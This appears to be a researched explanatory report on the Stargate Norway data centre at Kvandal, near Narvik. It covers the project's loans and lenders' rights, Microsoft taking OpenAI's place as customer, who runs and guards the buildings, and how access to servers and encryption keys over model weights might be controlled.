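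The loan is probably for the halls and not the chips. Latham & Watkins connect it to the development of a data centre "designed to house" new GPUs, whereas Nscale said its American loans would pay for GPUs. The loan also looks too small to cover both. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, but if a Rubin cost $40,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30,000 of them would cost $1.2 billion. If the loan covers only the halls, Nscale would need other money for the chips, perhaps from a second group of lenders with their own claims at the site.

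Nscale had used little of the loan by the summer. Dina puts Nscale's total debt at $137.4 million at the end of June, after the company had signed both the Narvik loan and the $1.4 billion loan for GPUs. Three months later the total was $5.5 billion. The totals don't show how much of the increase was for Narvik.

### What lenders can take after a default

Latham & Watkins call the loan a "senior secured project financing". *Senior* means these lenders are repaid before lower-ranking creditors. *Secured* means they have a claim on particular assets. *Project financing* means they rely mainly on the project's own income, here the rent from customers at Kvandal, rather than on the parent company's wealth.

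The law firm does not list the assets. Lenders to a project like this usually ask for a mortgage on the land and buildings, a pledge over the shares in the company that owns them, and rights over its bank accounts and the payments due from customers. Norwegian law also allows a business to pledge its operating equipment as a whole. If the company that owns the halls also bought the chips, the banks might have a claim on both. If a separate company bought the chips, the banks would need a pledge from that company too. Nscale could not give them a valid claim on chips that belonged to Microsoft or a leasing firm.

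A default can be a missed payment, but loan agreements usually also count other failures, such as finishing the building late. Lenders normally stop lending and negotiate first. If that fails, they can demand the whole debt at once, take the money in the pledged accounts, and enforce their security. For land and buildings in Norway, such as those at Bjerkvik, this generally means asking a court for a forced sale, because lenders can't simply take possession themselves.

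Selling the pledged shares is often quicker and does less damage. The company keeps its halls, staff and contracts, and gets a new parent company. Lenders have a strong reason to prefer this, since an empty data centre near Narvik would be worth much less than one with Microsoft paying rent. Large customers often ask lenders to promise to respect their contracts if the lenders take over the site. It is unknown whether Microsoft has such a promise.

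None of these steps would give a lender a right to the model weights. A borrower can pledge only what it owns, and the weights would belong to Microsoft or to the AI company whose model Microsoft was running. A bank that took over a server could keep the hardware but would not own any weights still stored on it, and copying them would very likely break trade secret law.

The hardware also offers some protection. A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a chip removed from its rack holds no model. Storage drives keep their data, so the protection of any weights saved on them would depend on the customer's encryption.

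A default could still matter a great deal to the customer, because the new owner would choose who ran the halls and so gain physical control of machines that might still be running with the weights in memory. If Microsoft didn't trust that owner, its safest course would be to erase the machines remotely before the handover, but it could do that only if it still had administrative control.

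## What was OpenAI's role as offtaker, and who is the customer now?

Microsoft is the customer at Kvandal, and the banks are relying on its rent for repayment of their loans. It signed a five-year contract in September 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, and expanded the deal in April 2026. OpenAI held talks with Nscale about renting part of the site but never reached an agreement. It now plans to rent computing power in Norway from Microsoft instead, which could make it an indirect customer of Nscale. Microsoft has since pulled out of an Nscale project in Britain, but its contracts at Kvandal appear to remain in force.

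### What an offtaker buys

An offtaker commits to buy what a project will produce, often before anyone has built it. The term comes from mining and energy. A wind farm developer, for example, may sign a 15-year contract to sell electricity to a utility, then use that contract to get a bank loan. At a data centre, the offtaker reserves computing capacity for a fixed number of years.

Kvandal depends on this kind of contract. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that income from Microsoft's first agreement would help pay for the project's construction and equipment. The agreement was worth about $6.2 billion over five years, or $1.24 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the computing capacity it expects in the first two buildings at $3.5 billion. Three years of rent at that rate would cover this cost, although Nscale also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest.

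The offtaker takes on some risk in return for a secure supply. Customers usually pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, so a fall in demand for AI would leave Microsoft paying for idle chips. Newer chips could also make the ones it is renting look expensive well before the five years are up. If Nscale finishes late, Microsoft may have to turn away its own customers or find capacity elsewhere at short notice.

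As owner, Nscale has to cover any cost overruns and find another tenant if Microsoft leaves after five years, but it keeps halls that could last for decades. A company that only runs the buildings earns a fee and is responsible for failures of power or cooling. As offtaker, Microsoft has only the rights in its contract. It can't sell the halls or borrow against them, and it can choose who runs them only if Nscale has agreed to that.

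### What OpenAI announced in July 2025

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker" at Kvandal, with an option to take more capacity over time. This wording does not commit OpenAI to buying capacity. OpenAI did not say that it had bought any or signed an agreement, and it gave no price, quantity, start date or contract length. The word "initial" suggests that the partners expected other customers from the beginning.

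OpenAI was just as cautious about the rest of the project, saying only that the joint venture was "expected" to own the site. Its firmest statement was that Nscale would design and build the data centre. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more definite, but he was praising the location without committing OpenAI to anything. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to bring Stargate to Europe if the conditions were right, and "we think we've found that in Narvik".

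Journalists soon treated OpenAI's opportunity as a commitment. In September 2025, Bloomberg described the July plan as a data centre with OpenAI as an "anchor customer", which normally means the large tenant whose contract makes a project possible. Microsoft had signed its contract eight days before the article appeared, so the term described Microsoft much better than OpenAI.

### Microsoft's two agreements

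Nscale, Aker and Microsoft signed the first agreement on 17 September 2025. Aker called it binding, a word OpenAI had not used about its own role. Microsoft was to receive the capacity in stages, starting in 2026.

Aker published the news as inside information, meaning information that could move its share price. European market rules, which Norway applies, generally require listed companies to publish such information promptly. If OpenAI had signed a contract for a large part of the site while Aker owned half of the project, Aker would probably have had to publish a similar notice, and none is known. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had not signed anything before March 2026, when Aker gave up its half.

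Nscale announced the expansion, which covers the Rubin chips due in 2027, on 14 April 2026. It said it would manage the project alone now that the joint venture had ended. Neither company gave a price for the expansion, so the $6.2 billion figure covers only the original agreement, and Microsoft's total commitment at Kvandal is probably larger.

The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) gave the first clear account of what had happened to OpenAI, reporting that it had been in talks about capacity at the campus but had not reached an agreement with Nscale. Quartz (2026), relaying a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, cited an unnamed source as saying that OpenAI had wanted to lease roughly half of the site.

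Both articles present the expansion as Microsoft taking the capacity that OpenAI had wanted. Microsoft may have replaced OpenAI in the business deal without taking the space OpenAI would have used. The size of the halls under construction suggests that the Rubin chips mostly replace older chips Microsoft had already ordered. If so, Microsoft still has only about half of the campus, and the other half, which OpenAI might have used, has no known tenant. If the Rubin chips come on top of the earlier order, Microsoft has nearly all of the planned 230 MW.

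The loans fit the first of these possibilities better. Nscale (2026) announced them in May and said they followed its "recently signed agreement", presumably the April expansion with Microsoft. But the lenders committed money only for the first half of the campus. They would have had less reason to leave out the second half if Microsoft had already promised to rent it, although lenders also finance large projects in stages for other reasons.

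### Why OpenAI chose to go through Microsoft

OpenAI had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to Quartz, OpenAI said that getting the Norwegian capacity through Microsoft would make better use of that money. A separate contract with Nscale would have added to its commitments when it was cutting back elsewhere. Earlier in April, it had paused Stargate UK, another project with Nscale, and blamed high energy costs and regulation.

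This explains why OpenAI could accept the outcome, but not why its talks with Nscale failed. CNBC's source said the two companies could not finalise terms, but did not say which ones. They may have disagreed about the price, the delivery dates or what guarantees OpenAI would give that it could pay. OpenAI may have ended the talks after deciding to use Azure, or turned to Azure because the talks were going badly. ITPro asked whether energy prices and regulation had played a part in Norway as well, and OpenAI declined to comment. Energy prices seem an unlikely reason, since cheap electricity was one of Narvik's main attractions.

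OpenAI denies that it has left Norway. Its spokesperson told ITPro and CNBC that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway". Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* is more specific and reports that OpenAI will lease the Narvik capacity through Microsoft.

Techzine's reading is reasonable, because the journalists were asking about Narvik. But OpenAI named no site, amount or date, and its statement would still be true if OpenAI used Microsoft's existing cloud data centres around Oslo and Stavanger. No public contract reserves any part of Kvandal for OpenAI, so its use of the site remains a vague plan.

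### Why some sources still name OpenAI

People who look up Stargate Norway will probably find OpenAI's announcement page first. The page still has its 2025 text, which doesn't mention Microsoft. It is good evidence of what the partners intended in July 2025 but little help in identifying the current customer.

Fenstad's article in Digi.no is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in September 2026, nearly five months after the news that OpenAI had not signed. But the article is about HENT's building contract, and Fenstad mentions OpenAI as the customer in half a sentence, without citing a source or a new agreement. The outdated photo caption, which still lists Aker as a builder, suggests that Digi.no reused background from 2025.

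OpenAI's April statement is better evidence because OpenAI knows whether it has a contract. Later sources, including Epoch AI and the November photo caption in Seglsten, suggest that Microsoft is the customer instead.

Fenstad could still be right in a loose sense if OpenAI uses chips at Kvandal through Azure, but OpenAI would then be in a weaker position than a direct customer. If the site opened late, OpenAI would have to complain to Microsoft, and ordinarily only Microsoft could claim compensation from Nscale. Microsoft could also move OpenAI's work to another data centre, unless OpenAI had negotiated a particular location.

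### After Microsoft left the British project

On 18 October 2026, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn as the main customer of Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, near London. The site may not get enough grid electricity until the 2030s. *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) links the decision to the delays, and Seglsten gives them as the reason. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes that The Telegraph did not say why Microsoft left.

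No public report suggests that Microsoft has cancelled either agreement at Kvandal. Nscale told The Telegraph that the grid problem had "no impact on our other contracts". *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's other projects with Nscale, including one in Norway, still seem to be on track.

Much of this reassurance comes from Nscale, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Microsoft did not comment to The Telegraph. But Nscale would take a serious legal risk by hiding the loss of such a large contract, because American law lets investors sue over misleading information in a share offering. Kvandal is also in a much better position than Loughton. Aker described the site's grid capacity as "secured" in 2025, and several buildings are already going up.

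In early November, Microsoft also turned down an option, worth tens of billions of dollars, to more than double its Texas contract with Nscale, Seglsten reports, citing the Financial Times. The original Texas contract remains, although Digi.no's headline describes the decision as another dropped contract. The decision matters for Kvandal mainly because it suggests that Microsoft is not eager to take all the capacity Nscale can offer. If half of the campus is still free, Nscale may have to find a different tenant for it.

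Tech.eu reported on 4 November that Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, had called the lost Microsoft contract "minor". He probably meant Loughton, since Seglsten's report on the Texas option came a day later. The description is fair in terms of size, because Loughton was to have about 23,000 of the roughly 200,000 chips that Nscale promised Microsoft in October 2025, or a little over a tenth. But Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder and had an interest in calming other investors.

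### Whether Microsoft could leave Kvandal over delays

Nscale's S-1 filing discloses some consequences of late delivery. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that Nscale's customer contracts set delivery milestones and service requirements, with penalties for delays. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can also end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a particular deadline.

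EconoTimes describes no such right for Microsoft. Aker's 2025 notice mentioned only "standard commercial terms and safeguards", a phrase that could cover a right to cancel but doesn't establish one. Microsoft's exact rights at Kvandal are therefore not public.

Under many large supply contracts, a supplier that misses a milestone pays the customer a set amount for each day or week until it delivers. If it still hasn't delivered by a later deadline, known as a long-stop date, the customer can cancel whatever is outstanding. The customer normally keeps and continues to pay for any capacity already in service. Microsoft probably has a similar right to cancel, because it is a large, experienced buyer with little reason to accept an open-ended delay. This is an inference from common practice and from Anthropic's terms.

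The existing delay at Kvandal probably does not let Microsoft leave the contract. Nscale says the two companies chose the later date together, so they would normally have changed the contract's deadlines to match. The new 2027 deadlines are the ones that matter. To meet them, Nscale has to finish the buildings, install the cooling and receive the chips from Nvidia, and it can be sure of controlling only the first two.

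Dina writes that Nscale's "flagship site in Norway" is six months behind, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. EconoTimes identifies the site as Glomfjord, which Nscale is developing for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction have delayed it. Kvandal is a separate and much larger project, and reports about the delayed site can make it sound worse than it is. Still, the problems at Glomfjord are a reason to doubt that Nscale will meet its dates at Kvandal.

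Microsoft would also have to weigh a dispute at Kvandal against the rest of its business with Nscale. EconoTimes reports that the two companies' agreements allow for payments of up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033. The original Kvandal agreement makes up about a seventh of that. The total comes from the September S-1, which was filed before Microsoft left Loughton, so it may be lower now.

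### Whose models could run there

Anthropic is Nscale's other very large customer, but it does not appear to have any capacity at Kvandal. Its August 2026 agreements, worth up to $44.6 billion, are for Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to EconoTimes. Fenstad also places that capacity at Monarch. Microsoft and Anthropic together account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's customer contracts, and other customers account for the remaining $15 billion, roughly. One of those smaller customers could have a contract at Kvandal, but no such contract is publicly known.

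For now, then, Microsoft will largely decide whose models run at the site. It has not said which ones it has in mind.

| Developer | How its models could come to run at Kvandal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI rents capacity there from Azure | Stated plan for Norway, with no site named |
| OpenAI | Microsoft uses the models in its own services | Inference, likely |
| Microsoft | Microsoft runs models it has developed | Inference, likely |
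| Anthropic and others | They rent from Azure, or Microsoft offers their models to its customers | Inference, possible |
| Norwegian companies and researchers | They get priority access to part of the site | Plan from 2025, not confirmed since |

OpenAI's models are the frontier models most likely to run at Kvandal, even if OpenAI never rents chips there. Microsoft has a licence to use them, sells access to them through Azure and builds them into Copilot, its AI assistant. It could therefore run them at Kvandal for its own customers without a new agreement about the site.

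Microsoft's public statements fit a general cloud service for European businesses better than a site set aside for one AI developer. Jon Tinter, who leads its business development, spoke of "Microsoft Cloud customers" when the companies signed the first agreement and of "Microsoft customers" when they expanded it. He used similar language in October 2025, when Nscale (2025) announced its wider deal with Microsoft. These phrases don't exclude OpenAI, which is itself an Azure customer. Norway is a convenient location for a European cloud service because Microsoft offers European business customers the option of keeping their data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association, to which Norway belongs.

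Anthropic's models could also reach Kvandal through Microsoft. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, separately from its later deal with Nscale. Microsoft also offers Claude to its own customers. Nothing links the Azure purchase or Microsoft's Claude offering to Norway.

The site will probably be used more for answering users' requests than for training new frontier models. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to hold 92 MW of computing equipment. They could train a large model, but the leading developers now plan campuses of a gigawatt or more, about ten times as much, for their biggest training runs.

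In July 2025 the partners also said they would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, and to offer surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe. Neither of Nscale's 2026 announcements about Microsoft and the loans repeats this. Norwegian users might still get space in the second half of the campus if it has no tenant, or they could rent from Microsoft like any other customer.

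Microsoft does not have to announce which models it runs in which building, and cloud companies rarely share this information. Even after the machines are running, outsiders may know who rents them without knowing whose models are on them.

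## Who runs the buildings from day to day, and who can reach the servers?

Nordscale, which Nscale controls through a 51% holding, is to run the buildings at Kvandal. Nscale's engineers will probably look after the servers. The companies have not announced who will guard the halls or issue access cards, but Nscale will most likely set the security rules, because it owns the halls and supervises security itself at its older site in Glomfjord. Microsoft can negotiate stricter rules in its contract and might post its own guards at Kvandal.

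### "Solely managed by Nscale"

In April 2026, Nscale called Kvandal "a project solely managed by Nscale". Less than three months later, Nscale (2026) announced that it had set up Nordscale with Nordkraft to manage the same data centre. Both statements can be true because they refer to different kinds of management.

In April, Nscale explained that it no longer needed Aker's agreement on matters such as financing or customers, because their joint venture was over. Nordscale has the narrower job of managing "data center facilities", which means keeping the buildings working.

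Nordkraft had been providing operational services at the site since 2025, so Nscale's April statement can't have meant that no other company would help run it. Nscale owns most of Nordscale, so it could reasonably count Nordscale's work as its own management. The statement is misleading only if people take it as a promise that everyone working in the halls will be an Nscale employee.

### What Nordkraft brings

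Nordkraft is based in Narvik and dates back to 1910. It belongs to municipalities in the region and to Jämtkraft, a municipally owned Swedish energy company. Local authorities in two countries therefore have an indirect stake in the company that will run the buildings.

Nordkraft already operates power stations and a grid around the clock, and much of the equipment in a data centre is similar, including transformers, switchgear, pumps and backup power. Its chief executive, Eirik Frantzen, said that running critical infrastructure is one of the group's core competencies. Nscale's announcement doesn't mention Nordkraft having any experience of running servers.

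According to the announcement, Nordscale was to start work in 2026 from an office on the site and recruit for facilities, technical and corporate jobs, including mechanical work, human resources, and health and safety. It planned to use other businesses for cleaning, catering, logistics, landscaping, snow removal, maintenance and "specialist technical services". Maintenance and "specialist technical services" could cover anything from servicing a pump to replacing a GPU. The Energy Mag notes that the companies did not disclose how many people Nordscale would employ or the partnership's financial terms.

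Nordkraft also owns and operates the regional power grid, which has about 52,000 customers. A grid owner can in principle shut down a data centre by disconnecting its supply. Nordkraft may not have this power over the whole campus, because a 230 MW site could connect directly to Statnett's national grid. Norwegian energy law requires grid companies to treat their customers neutrally, so Nordkraft could not lawfully use the grid to win a dispute about Nordscale. Even an unlawful disconnection would only stop the machines, without giving Nordkraft access to anything stored on them.

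### What 51% decides and 49% can block

Under Norwegian company law, the shareholders of a private limited company like Nordscale elect its board by a simple majority of the votes cast, so Nscale could fill every seat that the shareholders control. The board appoints the managing director and approves the budget. Nscale could therefore choose who runs Nordscale and how many people it employs, even if Nordkraft objected. (Employees can demand a board seat once a company has more than 30 of them, but that would not give Nordkraft any more votes.)

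Larger changes need two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. They include altering the company's articles, issuing new shares, merging with another company and winding the business up. Nordkraft can block any of these with its 49%, so Nscale couldn't, for example, shrink Nordkraft's holding by making Nordscale issue a large block of new shares to Nscale. If Nscale sold its shares to someone else, Nordkraft would also normally have the right to take them over, unless the articles exclude it.

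The owners can change much of this by agreement. Partners in a joint company usually sign a shareholders' agreement that sets how many directors each appoints and lists decisions that need both partners' consent. With almost half the shares, Nordkraft was in a good position to ask for a veto over the budget or the choice of managing director. No such agreement is public, so Nscale could have less control of Nordscale than a 51% stake normally gives.

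Nordscale's contract with the Nscale company that owns the halls probably matters more than the shareholdings. The owner can decide what to hire Nordscale for, which rooms Nordscale's staff may enter and whether to renew the contract. Nordkraft's shares in Nordscale give it no vote in the Nscale company. If the partners fell out, Nscale could hire a different operator, subject to whatever notice and compensation it had promised. Nordkraft would then own 49% of a company that had lost its main, and probably only, customer.

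### Who repairs the servers

Nscale was recruiting engineers in Narvik under its own name eleven days after the announcement about Nordscale. Its job advertisement *Infrastructure Operations Engineers*, last updated on 17 July 2026, offers 12 permanent posts. The engineers will work shifts on site, manage installations and upgrades, monitor power, cooling and network connections, and handle difficult customer support problems. Applicants need expertise in server administration and at least four years' experience in data centres.

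The advertisement doesn't name Kvandal, but Nscale has no other site in the municipality that would need shift engineers soon. Fenstad reports that Nscale's proposed 140 MW data centre at Ballangsleira was still waiting for grid capacity in September. Nscale's own job board lists almost identical duties under *Infrastructure Operations Engineer (Narvik)*, so the recruitment site named the right employer.

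Twelve engineers could keep about two people on duty at all times, since it takes five or six employees to fill one position around the clock after allowing for holidays and sick leave. Two people seem too few to maintain a campus with more than 400 racks, so Nscale probably plans to hire more or use outside contractors.

These posts are the best evidence that Nscale's staff will work on the machines, although the advertisement doesn't mention repairs. Nscale's job advertisement *Infrastructure Operations Manager* describes a team at its site in Sauda, in south-western Norway, that installs and maintains hardware, replaces failed parts and keeps a stock of spares. Nscale probably wants the same arrangement at Kvandal.

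The Narvik engineers' duties overlap with Nordscale's, since both are meant to handle power and cooling. They may divide the work at the rack, with Nordscale maintaining the pumps and transformers while Nscale's engineers monitor the servers and call Nordscale when something goes wrong. It is also possible that Nscale advertised the posts because Nordscale was just starting up, and that some of the engineers will move there later.

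In Norway's data centres, the operator, a subcontractor or the customer may maintain and replace servers, according to *Arbeidsoppgaver i datasenternæringen* (Thorbjørnsen, Oppegaard and Steen, 2026). Customers tend to do this work themselves in colocation, where they own the equipment. The study, carried out for Fafo, a Norwegian social research foundation, draws on 34 interviews, 21 of them with commercial operators. Practice elsewhere doesn't settle who does the work at Kvandal, but Microsoft appears to rent Nscale's chips there, so the job would more naturally fall to Nscale or someone it hires.

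### Guards, access cards and visitors

Neither the Nordscale announcement nor the Narvik job advertisements specify who will guard the site, handle access cards or escort visitors. Nordscale's list of services to buy in includes snow removal but not security. This is only weak evidence that security will stay with Nscale, because the list was not meant to be complete.

Glomfjord, about 200 km south-west of Narvik, offers a better clue. Nscale's *Datacenter Security Manager (Glomfjord)* describes a job in which an Nscale employee directs guards supplied by Securitas, a Swedish security company. The manager supervises reception, patrols, identity checks and visitor escorts, and makes sure the cameras, alarms and access-control system work.

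Nscale could use the same arrangement at Kvandal, in which case Nordscale's staff would need the security manager's approval to enter the halls, like any other contractor. It could also give Nordscale the whole job. *Facilities Manager*, another Nscale advertisement for Glomfjord, lists security among the building systems the manager looks after, alongside power and cooling. Managing those systems is close to what Nordscale is to do at Kvandal. The employer at Glomfjord is NScale Drift AS (*drift* means operations), so Nscale didn't need a local partner to run the data centre there.

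Nscale's head office is likely to write the security rules for Kvandal, whoever does the work there. Nscale's job advert *Vice President, Global Physical & Data Center Security* describes an executive responsible for guarding and access control at every data centre the company owns or uses. Nscale has also advertised for an inspector to check physical security at its own sites and those of outside providers.

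Nscale has planned a further layer of supervision for data centres that other companies run. Nscale's *Senior Manager, Data Centre Vendor Operations & Governance* describes someone who sets and enforces standards for outside operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The standards cover security and "remote hands", meaning on-site staff who carry out physical tasks, such as moving a cable, for an engineer elsewhere. The operators must also write down their maintenance procedures for Nscale to review. It isn't clear whether this manager would oversee Nordscale, which Nscale only partly owns.

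The people who administer the access-card system have more control over who enters the buildings than the guards do. A guard normally lets in anyone whose card the system accepts, but an administrator can add a name to the list of people allowed in, perhaps from an office in another country. A tenant that wants to know who can reach its servers should therefore ask who can edit that list and who reviews the changes.

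### Who could stand beside a server

At least six groups could have a reason to be near the servers at Kvandal, but there is good public evidence about only some of them.

| Group | Documented for Kvandal | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Building staff and cleaners | Nordscale is to manage the buildings and buy in cleaning and maintenance | They enter the data halls for particular jobs and spend most of their time elsewhere |
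| Server technicians | Nscale has advertised 12 engineering posts in Narvik | The operator, a subcontractor or the customer repairs servers |
| The customer's staff | No published arrangement | Customers who rent servers seldom need to come, except for inspections |
| Equipment makers' engineers | No published arrangement | They help with installation and difficult repairs, often under escort |
| Construction workers | HENT has contracts for three buildings, due for completion in 2027 | Fences and guards keep them out of halls in use |
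| Guards | No published arrangement | A security firm provides them, and some customers add their own |

Building staff will probably get closer to the servers at Kvandal than they would in an older data centre. Air-cooled servers need only cold air from the room, so a cooling technician can do most of the work in a separate plant room. In Nvidia's newest racks, pipes carry liquid coolant to the chips. If a pipe leaks, someone from the building team may have to work within arm's reach of the GPUs. Leaks have already contributed to delays at Glomfjord, so such visits may not be rare.

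The customer's staff would most likely be Microsoft employees. If OpenAI rented capacity at Kvandal through Microsoft, it would have no right to visit unless Microsoft had arranged one. OpenAI might then never see the machines running its model and might have to rely on Microsoft's account of how well Nscale protected them.

A customer can also get dedicated technicians without sending its own staff. Lefdal Mine Data Centers, which runs a data centre in a former mine in western Norway, advertised in July 2026 for a technician to support a single customer. The technician works for the data centre, installs and repairs servers, and arranges warranty work with the hardware makers. Microsoft might prefer a few such named technicians to a large pool of Nscale staff, because it could vet each of them and would notice anyone unfamiliar.

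Engineers from Dell or Nvidia would mostly come when the local team couldn't fix a fault or while new racks were being installed. They know the equipment better than anyone else on site and may need to plug in laptops and diagnostic tools. An escort who doesn't understand what they are doing offers little protection, so a careful tenant would want both a guard and a technician to accompany them.

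Construction workers are likely to be the largest group on site for some time. Nscale plans to fill the campus in stages, so some halls may be running while HENT and other contractors work next door. Thorbjørnsen and colleagues found that large data centre projects often use many subcontractors, some from abroad, as well as unskilled workers and night shifts. This makes it hard to know everyone by sight, so a stranger may go unnoticed, even at night.

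Nscale has kept some direct authority over the building site. Its job advert *Health & Safety Site Director (KU)* is for a post in Narvik on "Stargate Norway". KU is the Norwegian abbreviation for the coordinator who oversees safety during construction. This person can influence where contractors work and how they move around the site. However, the post is about preventing accidents, and the advert doesn't show who will keep builders out of halls with live servers.

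### What a tenant can demand

Nscale's customers can negotiate over physical security. Nscale's *Physical Security Policy & Contracts Manager* describes an employee who reviews the security terms in customers' contracts, argues against those Nscale finds impractical, and keeps a register of what Nscale has promised. The employee also helps customers' auditors check that Nscale has kept its promises. Microsoft is one of Nscale's two largest customers, so it should be able to get strict terms. The terms it agreed for Kvandal are not public.

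Where several tenants share a hall, the simplest protection is a locked metal cage around each tenant's racks, with its own door and access list. If Microsoft rents whole buildings, it can restrict access to the entire hall instead. Many data centres also have mantraps, small lobbies in which the second door opens only after the first has closed, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. None of these barriers stops a dishonest technician who is on the access list.

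Cameras help with that problem if they cover the racks as well as the doors. Microsoft has told its customers that cameras in its own data centres film the front and back of every rack, and that people pass through metal detectors. Microsoft may ask for something similar at Kvandal. A recording doesn't stop a theft, and it is useful only if somebody checks it before it is deleted. The tenant is better protected if it keeps its own copy, because otherwise the company whose staff are under suspicion may control the evidence.

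Nscale's job advertisements mention cages, mantraps and cameras, but not two-person entry or the destruction of drives. Individual contracts may still require both.

Under a two-person rule, the lock opens only when two authorised people present their cards, and neither may stay in the hall alone. The rule works best if the two have different employers, such as an Nscale technician and a guard paid by Microsoft, because a thief would then have to recruit someone from each company. The rule is expensive because it requires more staff. If Nscale had only two engineers on duty at Kvandal and both had to attend every repair, nobody would be left to deal with a second fault.

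Vetting is meant to keep unsuitable people off the access list. Lefdal requires a background check for its technician, as well as an enhanced police certificate, for which it cites Norway's Electronic Communications Act. These checks can reveal a criminal record or a false CV. They are less useful against someone with a clean past who later accepts a bribe or comes under pressure from a foreign intelligence service. It can also be harder to check applicants who have spent most of their lives abroad, and Nscale's Narvik posts are open to people who speak only English.

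Storage drives need their own rule because they leave the building during routine repairs. If a drive fails under warranty, the manufacturer usually wants it back, and a failed drive may still hold readable data. A tenant can insist that no drive leaves the site whole. Staff then record the drive's serial number and shred the drive while a witness from the tenant's side watches. The tenant or Nscale has to pay for this, either by giving up the warranty replacement or by buying an option to keep failed drives, which Dell and other server makers sell. Encryption makes a lost drive much less dangerous, but shredding still protects the tenant if someone has set up the encryption badly or the keys leak.

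## Who would hold administrator rights and encryption keys over model weights stored there?

No known public document assigns administrator rights or encryption keys at Kvandal. Who holds them depends on how the tenant rents the machines. Microsoft, the only customer with a known contract, will probably run its own cloud on Nscale's servers. It would then hold most of the administrator rights and the keys for the models it serves itself. Nscale would have physical control and might keep some access to the small controllers that start, reset and update the servers. If OpenAI rented capacity there from Microsoft, OpenAI could hold the keys to its own weights but would depend on Microsoft for nearly everything beneath its software.

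### Where the weights are readable

Developers normally store a model's weights as encrypted files, but nobody can run the model while they are encrypted. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used".

On an ordinary server, the main processor gets a key from a key service, reads the encrypted weights file and decrypts it in its own memory. It then passes the weights to the GPUs, which hold them for as long as the model is running. Decrypted weights may therefore be in the processor's memory briefly and in GPU memory for weeks.

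A large model also has to be spread over several chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need a terabyte of memory, and a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so at least four would have to share it. A full rack of 72 GPUs has 75 terabytes of fast memory, according to Nscale's *NVIDIA Accelerated GPU Nodes*, and could hold many copies. If Microsoft used all its Rubins at Kvandal to serve one popular model, there could be readable weights in more than 400 racks at once, and a thief would need only one complete copy.

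### What keys and secure hardware protect against

In the simplest form of disk encryption, the cloud provider manages the keys. This protects the tenant's data from someone who steals a drive but not from the provider's own staff. Nscale's *Infrastructure Services* promises that Nscale encrypts customers' data on its disks and networks, separates the keys by tenant, and requires logged approval before its own operators get access. Customers with stricter needs can have their own keys or connect an outside key management system. Nscale does not explain who can use the keys in its standard service.

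A tenant that holds its own keys can store them in another country and release one only when a server needs to load a model. The provider's staff could then copy the encrypted file but not read it. The tenant could also refuse to release the key after a dispute or a break-in. A server that restarted could not then load the model, but a copy that was already running would be unaffected.

Large companies often keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts data internally. An intruder who gets into the key service may use the key for a while but can't copy it out of the device. Many servers contain a smaller, related device called a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and records which software the machine loaded at startup.

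Remote attestation lets the tenant check a server before sending it a key. As the server starts, its chips measure the firmware and software, then sign a report with a secret the manufacturer built into the hardware. The tenant's key service compares the report with a list of approved versions and releases the key only if they match. This guards against altered firmware and someone loading the weights on an unapproved machine. It doesn't reveal flaws in approved software, and it works only if the tenant can trust the manufacturer's signature.

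Confidential computing protects the weights after the server has received the key. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, by the American software company Red Hat, describes a system that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of memory. The server's administrators, operating system and hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines) can't read this area. The GPUs need similar protection because they do most of the computation. OpenAI hoped in 2024 that developers would eventually be able to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that only GPUs belonging to authorised companies could decrypt them.

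Both generations of Nvidia chip planned for Kvandal, Blackwell (which includes the GB300) and Rubin, support confidential computing, but Rubin probably protects data better. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, it advertised the new rack as the first to protect data across the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them. If Rubins have replaced the GB300s in Microsoft's order, Microsoft will probably get better protection as well as more computing power. But a tenant has to choose to use these features, and neither Microsoft nor Nscale has said it will use them at Kvandal.

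OpenAI warned in 2024 that versions of the technology for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless. Researchers have recently found ways for people with physical access to the machines to weaken some of these protections. A tenant using them would still need guards, escorts and vetted technicians. It would also need controls on its own staff, because an employee with permission to copy the weights doesn't have to break any encryption.

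AI developers may soon rely much more on confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a roughly 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services built around it by mid-2027. The first halls at Kvandal are also due in 2027. In the design the essay describes, a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' questions.

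### Control below the operating system

Administrative control of a server covers its baseboard management controller as well as its operating system. The controller is a small separate computer, built into modern servers, that works even when the main machine is off. Engineers use it to manage servers remotely.

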